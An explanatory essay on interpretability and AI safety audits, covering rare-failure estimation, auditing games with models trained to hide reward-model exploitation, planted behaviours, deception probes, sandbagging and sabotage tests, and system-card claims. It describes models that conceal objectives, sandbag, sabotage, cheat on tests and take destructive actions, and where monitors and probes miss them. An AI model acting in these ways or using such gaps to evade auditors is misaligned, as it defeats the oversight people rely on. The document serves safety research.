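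The main use would be to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in samples. In ARC's example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. The difficult part is knowing that the conditions are independent. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so ordinary testing before then might never reveal the problem.

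### Progress on random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain layered networks with random weights and random inputs. Their method works out the distribution of each layer's activations from the previous layer's.

The first step is easy to do by hand. If a unit has weights 3 and 4 on two inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted sum is normal with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. If the unit turns negative values into zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to within 1% by sampling would take roughly 21,000 runs.

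In later layers the activations are correlated and no longer normally distributed. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which start with the means and covariances and go on to measure finer departures from a normal distribution. If they track cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

With 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times more efficient, but with eight they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the method is often slower in actual running time. It did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it had an error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times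 smaller than 1 in 5,695. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities that small.

The 432-parameter network is a poor fit for this method. It has only 16 units, while the method relies on wide layers. It applies the same weights ten times in a row, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to handle, because reusing weights allows more structure to arise. Most importantly, the network is trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, so the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to collect this information during training, with a small update at every step, but has not yet shown how.

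Even for random networks, it is unclear how far the formulas can go. The contest, which AIcrowd runs with ARC, asks for estimates of average activations within a fixed computing budget and allows any method, including sampling. The blog post *predicting a network without running*, an unofficial account by the entrant jamesrahenry, reports that refined forms of sampling led the first scored round, on networks with 32 layers of 256 units. It also reports another team's calculation that a perfect version of the standard formulas would have come about fifth. jamesrahenry's own tests suggest that formulas and sampling are almost equally good at that size, and that formulas stay ahead to greater depths in wider networks.

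### An explanation nobody can read

A good estimate doesn't have to help anyone understand the network. ARC expects trained networks to contain structures far too complicated for a person to follow. It imagines an algorithm that would calculate the estimate from an explanation written in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. In AlgZoo, ARC says its approach is best described as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

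Someone who thinks explanations are for people will object that ARC has changed the subject, because such an explanation, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's zip file, may give nobody any insight. ARC can reply that people often want to know how a system will behave, and that a reliable failure rate is more useful for this than a picture. That is a good reply if one needs the failure rate, but we can't tell from an accuracy of 95.3% which sequences the network gets wrong or what would happen if we pushed its state along the spiral. We would need separate estimates to answer those questions.

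The standard also depends on parts more than it seems to. ARC's researcher describes mechanistic methods as breaking a network into pieces that can't "conspire", which requires each piece to be simple and independent of the others. Many of ARC's algorithms build the final estimate from terms that we have no reason to think are correlated. These terms are parts of the calculation and need not match any unit or direction in the network. If someone found such terms for the 432-parameter network, they could divide its accuracy into separate contributions, even if nobody could say what any of the 11 remaining units is for.

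## Safety audits: how much understanding each kind of claim needs

Nobody fully understands ARC's recurrent network with 432 weights, but developers have to decide whether language models with billions of weights are safe to release. They rely partly on audits, in which someone examines a model to test a particular claim about its safety. Checking some of these claims requires almost no understanding of how the model works, while checking others requires more than anyone has.

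### A model with a concealed objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game, in which one group trains a problem into a model and other people try to find it. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, four human teams investigated a language model that exploited errors in reward models and hid this. A reward model is a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would, and developers use its scores to train language models. If it scores one kind of answer too highly, a language model may learn to give that kind of answer even when people don't want it.

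Anthropic later repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using the same three stages. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to *When are concealment features learned*, the other two stages trained it to exploit those biases and to resist interrogation. The researchers trained it to exploit the biases through preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Anthropic reports that the finished model withstands black-box red-teaming, in which testers who can see only its inputs and outputs try to expose it.

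Three of the four human teams found the original model's objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). People who know the answer can't play again, so Anthropic built an agent, a language model that uses tools on its own, to play the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may be too favourable because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent.

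Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the model's behaviour. To win, the agent only had to say what the objective was, not explain how the weights produced it.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

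Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, because one is too few to compare tools on. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. To teach the models not to reveal their behaviours, they gave them evasive answers to imitate and, for some models, also penalised revealing answers.

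An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished each run with ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the success rates.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
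| Many generated conversations in which the model writes the user's part | No | 53.2% |
| Many generated questions with the first words of the answer supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three successful tools used a second language model to write the inputs. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

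Internal tools helped with the easiest target models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against revealing it. Averaged over the five internal tools, the success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. It hardly changed on models with the same milder training that had learned from conversations, and it fell by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

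There were some successes despite the averages. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and 8 of 16 with features from a sparse autoencoder. The features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. Two of the external tools each reached 15 of 16.

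In another case, the agent failed to follow up on relevant features. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same features, so these results measure the agent as well as the tools.

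The planted behaviours are probably also easier to isolate than behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training changes only a small, interpretable subset of a model's representations. A tool that finds such a change could still miss a problem spread across the whole network.

### Showing that a known property is present

The least demanding claim is that a model has some property the auditor already knows how to recognise. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model is making a statement that it represents as false. A linear probe turns the model's state h into a score for this. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses

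score = (w · h)/κ + b

where w is a direction in activation space, w · h is the state's reading along it, κ is the typical size of a state, and b is a constant. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

log(1 + e^(−y × score))

where y is 1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A score of 2 adds about 0.13 to the total if the statement is a falsehood, but 2.13 if it isn't. The probe therefore learns to give high scores to falsehoods and low scores to everything else.

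What the probe detects depends on its training examples. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows a method by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which uses pairs of examples that state a fact either truthfully or deceptively. The researchers record the model's states while it processes the fact and train a probe to tell the two versions apart. They score a new response by averaging the probe's scores over all its tokens.

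*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use tools under pressure. The probe for falsified results had an AUC of 0.979, so it nearly always scored a run with falsification higher than one without. But at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected only 56.8% of the runs with falsification. With false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it detected 18.9%.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate per turn can flag many honest runs. Suppose each run has twenty turns, a single alarm flags the whole run, and false alarms are independent. An honest run then has a 33% chance of being flagged, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ is about 0.33. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain falsification, the auditor catches about 57 of them but must also check about 3,300 honest runs. That may be acceptable if checking a run takes little effort, but an alarm by itself would be poor evidence of falsification.

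The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of their runs. The probe therefore can't have identified how Gemini produced the falsehoods. It detected a pattern in how GLM-4.7-Flash represents them, which is enough for a claim of this type.

A single direction, the simplest kind of geometry, can therefore support the claim, even if the model doesn't use that direction. In the Mess3 network, a detector could have used the plane that showed the belief best, although that plane had almost no effect on the output. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether detecting lies requires something richer, such as a plane or a nonlinear combination of features, but a richer probe would still only detect lies.

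The auditor does have to test the probe in conditions like those it will be used in. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.999 for a probe on a one-billion-parameter model. It also tests probes on answers written in eight styles, including a pirate's and Shakespeare's. To find out whether the probes were fragile because of their training data, the researchers retrained some on four of the styles and tested them on the other four.

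### Finding a problem nobody has named

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong can't train a probe for it. They need hypotheses, which can come from geometry, dynamics or coarse summaries. The source doesn't matter much if the auditor can check the hypotheses, and the explanation behind a hypothesis can even be wrong. For example, a misleading feature label or a strange continuation of a text is useful if it leads to the right question.

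A summary may omit what the auditor is looking for, though. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to conceal it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model and summarised them in reports. A human researcher then read the reports and a selection of transcripts, and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

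On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and a report. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for misalignment instead of 3, the average rises by less than 0.06. The benign models also sometimes behaved erratically, which made such a small difference harder to see. The average is too coarse-grained a description to distinguish a model that sabotages rarely but flagrantly from one that is slightly unreliable everywhere.

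The approach works less well when the hypotheses are hard to check. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that perform below their ability on a test. A red team made two such models and three benign ones, and also gave models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes.

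The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three benign models, whose odd habits made ordinary results look suspicious. The probes correctly indicated sandbagging in one model, but harmless habits also caused false positives, and the team found the results hard to trust. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly, the same number it would have gotten by accusing all five.

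Bottled water was easier because the agent could ask for advice and see what the model recommended. When a model fails a test, the failure looks the same whether it can't do the task or is withholding the answer. An account of how the model produces its answers would help distinguish the two, but the blue team didn't have one.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Developers also claim that a change, such as more training or steering, will have a certain effect. A correlation is not enough to support such a claim.

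The honesty steering in AuditBench shows how a direction can change a model's answers in a way that its label misdescribes. Sheshadri and colleagues subtracted the activations for a dishonest response from those for an honest one and added the difference to the model's state. This should have made the models more truthful about their hidden behaviours, but the steered models often reported misalignment that they did not have, which sent the auditing agent after false leads.

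Claims about features that are active during concealment need the same caution. *When are concealment features learned* starts from an analysis that found 43 features more active when the replicated model conceals its objective. One of the four features the paper examines closely is absent in the model before training. This makes it a good candidate for a cause, but testing whether concealment depends on it would require changing the feature and observing the model.

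Causal evidence is sometimes enough without any explanation of the computation. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, and nobody had to know how the models had suppressed their answers. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training as a way to remove possible sandbagging. The training works less well for detecting sandbagging, because it sometimes improved benign models too.

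This evidence may not hold for other changes. Training the models on tasks where they were not sandbagging failed to restore their performance on the tasks where they were. Training therefore doesn't always remove sandbagging, and past successes don't show when it will fail.

Geometry can help when an intervention's effect is immediate. For example, steering along the curve of weekdays moved a model's answer through the days in order, while steering in a straight line did not. If the effect has to last, an auditor also needs to understand the dynamics, because only a push along a line attractor persists. A coarse description can be enough if it is closed and the intervention acts only through its coarse states.

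The effects of further training are harder to predict from any of these descriptions, because training changes the weights and may change the curve or the attractor. To predict them, a developer needs evidence about how training alters the structure, or an experiment with the training they plan to use.

### Showing that a behaviour never occurs

The claim that requires the most understanding is that a model will not do something dangerous, even on rare inputs. An auditor can prove that a behaviour exists by finding one example, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent.

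Sampling can bound a model's failure rate. If the model doesn't fail on any of 2,100 independent samples, its failure rate is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, that would still allow about 1,400 failures daily. The bound also holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and audits usually choose unusual inputs on purpose.

Sampling is almost useless if the behaviour depends on a rare trigger, like the year 2032 in Hilton's example. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models similarly perform worse unless the input contains something like a password.

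An account of the mechanism could do better by showing that no input leads to the behaviour, but then what it leaves out becomes crucial. Suppose a model acts dangerously when a certain score exceeds 500, and write

score = explained part + residue

Suppose the explained part of the score has a standard deviation of 10 and never exceeds 50. The residue is zero on all but one input in a million, where it is 1,000. Its variance is about 1, compared with 100 for the explained part, so the explanation accounts for 99% of the variation in the score. But the residue causes every dangerous action. Because a small average error doesn't rule out rare large values, an auditor would have to explain the residue or prove that it never exceeds 450.

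A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is a residue of this kind, and nobody has such a bound for it in a large model. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to support a weaker claim, a reliable probability of rare failures, but nobody has yet made them work well even for small trained networks.

A description of a computation's geometry and dynamics can support a claim that a behaviour is absent only if it comes with a bound on everything it omits. Yip and colleagues derived such a bound for one layer of a modular addition network, and it held for every input. A coarse summary can also be enough if it is exactly closed and its allowed states exclude the behaviour. Neither approach requires the explanation to have separate parts, but separability would be useful in practice because the bound would be much easier to calculate if the parts had limited effects on one another.

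### What developers conclude

In the June 2026 system card describing how it tested Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. The claim about awareness is that a known property is present in particular episodes. Tested probes or features could support it if "aware" means that the model represents the actions as forbidden. They would not show that strengthening this representation would stop the actions, because that is a claim about the effect of changing the model.

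Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes the more general claim that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This followed an earlier assessment that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. A competent search is enough to support the claim as a report of what the auditors found. To show that no such properties exist, the audit would also have to cover rare inputs and the unexplained part of the model.

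*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about an earlier card. It praises the card's openness about its limits but argues that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods warrant. It doesn't argue that the model is unsafe. Reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down, and the card may underestimate how often the model can tell it is being tested. Most of the evaluators also came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

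A safety case has to make the link between evidence and conclusion explicit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" allows some risk, and a narrow context may exclude many of the inputs an auditor would otherwise have to cover. But if one step of the argument is that a model has no hidden objective, the argument needs evidence that the searches that found none would have found one if it existed. Auditing games are meant to measure this, though Taylor and colleagues warn that their game, with ten models and one blue team, is too small to provide detection rates.

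### Reading what a model is ready to say

An audit would be easier if the dangerous part of a distributed computation had to pass through a small, readable set of states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee, Lindsey and others at Anthropic, suggests that something like this may happen in Claude. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small share of its activity available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action, while most processing happens outside this "workspace".

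*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool the researchers built to measure how internal activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and the researchers call the representations of these concepts the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

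The J-space is in some ways like a separable part. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When Anthropic's researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Researchers can therefore describe what the J-space contributes and test that description by removing it, even though the computation is spread over many units.

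The J-space could be a good source of hypotheses for an auditor, and of evidence that a property is present. If a concept related to sabotage appears there during an ordinary task, it is worth investigating. Its absence is weaker evidence, because most of what the model does, including simple recall and fluent speech, does not involve the J-space. A learned habit of inserting a certain bug might not involve it either.

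Finding nothing in the J-space would be better evidence about behaviour that requires several steps of planning if someone showed that all such planning passes through it. Even then, a lens based on averages could miss an activation whose effect depends on the context, as with the switches of the lamp. Suppose an activation raises a word's score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, although it changes the score every time.

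### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards an understanding complete enough to rule behaviours out. Neel Nanda, who helped reverse-engineer the modular addition network, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has largely given up this goal. He and his colleagues explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. They recommend choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real aim. They would also try simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes, and design new ones only when these fail.

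In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the pivot as a way to affect the safety of today's models. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that models are too messy to understand well enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". He thinks the field has already produced useful things for safety and can produce more if it accepts this limit.

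AuditBench supports some of this. Simple external tools worked better than the internal ones, and judging the tools by how much insight they seemed to give would not have shown this. Some tools that found good evidence in separate tests did not help the agent at all. The 432-parameter network gives little reason to expect a complete account of a language model soon.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers will neglect understanding if they judge it by performance. Interpretability methods take extra work, but people compare them with black-box methods that don't. Researchers then keep whatever beats the baseline, even if it explains nothing. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

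A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a different objection, that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. This is a fair reason not to require a practical plan for every project, but it doesn't help decide which projects without a plan to fund. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads, a type of attention head, with leading to better designs for another kind of language model, and causal abstraction with improving steering. These cases show that work on mechanisms can have practical benefits, but neither provides a safety guarantee.

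The two camps could agree about much of an audit. To detect a known property or find a planted behaviour, an auditor should use whatever works best in tests, which at present is often a simple method. The camps differ over claims that something is absent, which Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to guarantee. If he is right, developers will have to base such claims on something else or stop making them. Proxy tasks like AuditBench may be slow to show it if he is wrong, because they score auditors on finding a planted behaviour and not on tightening the bound on the residue.
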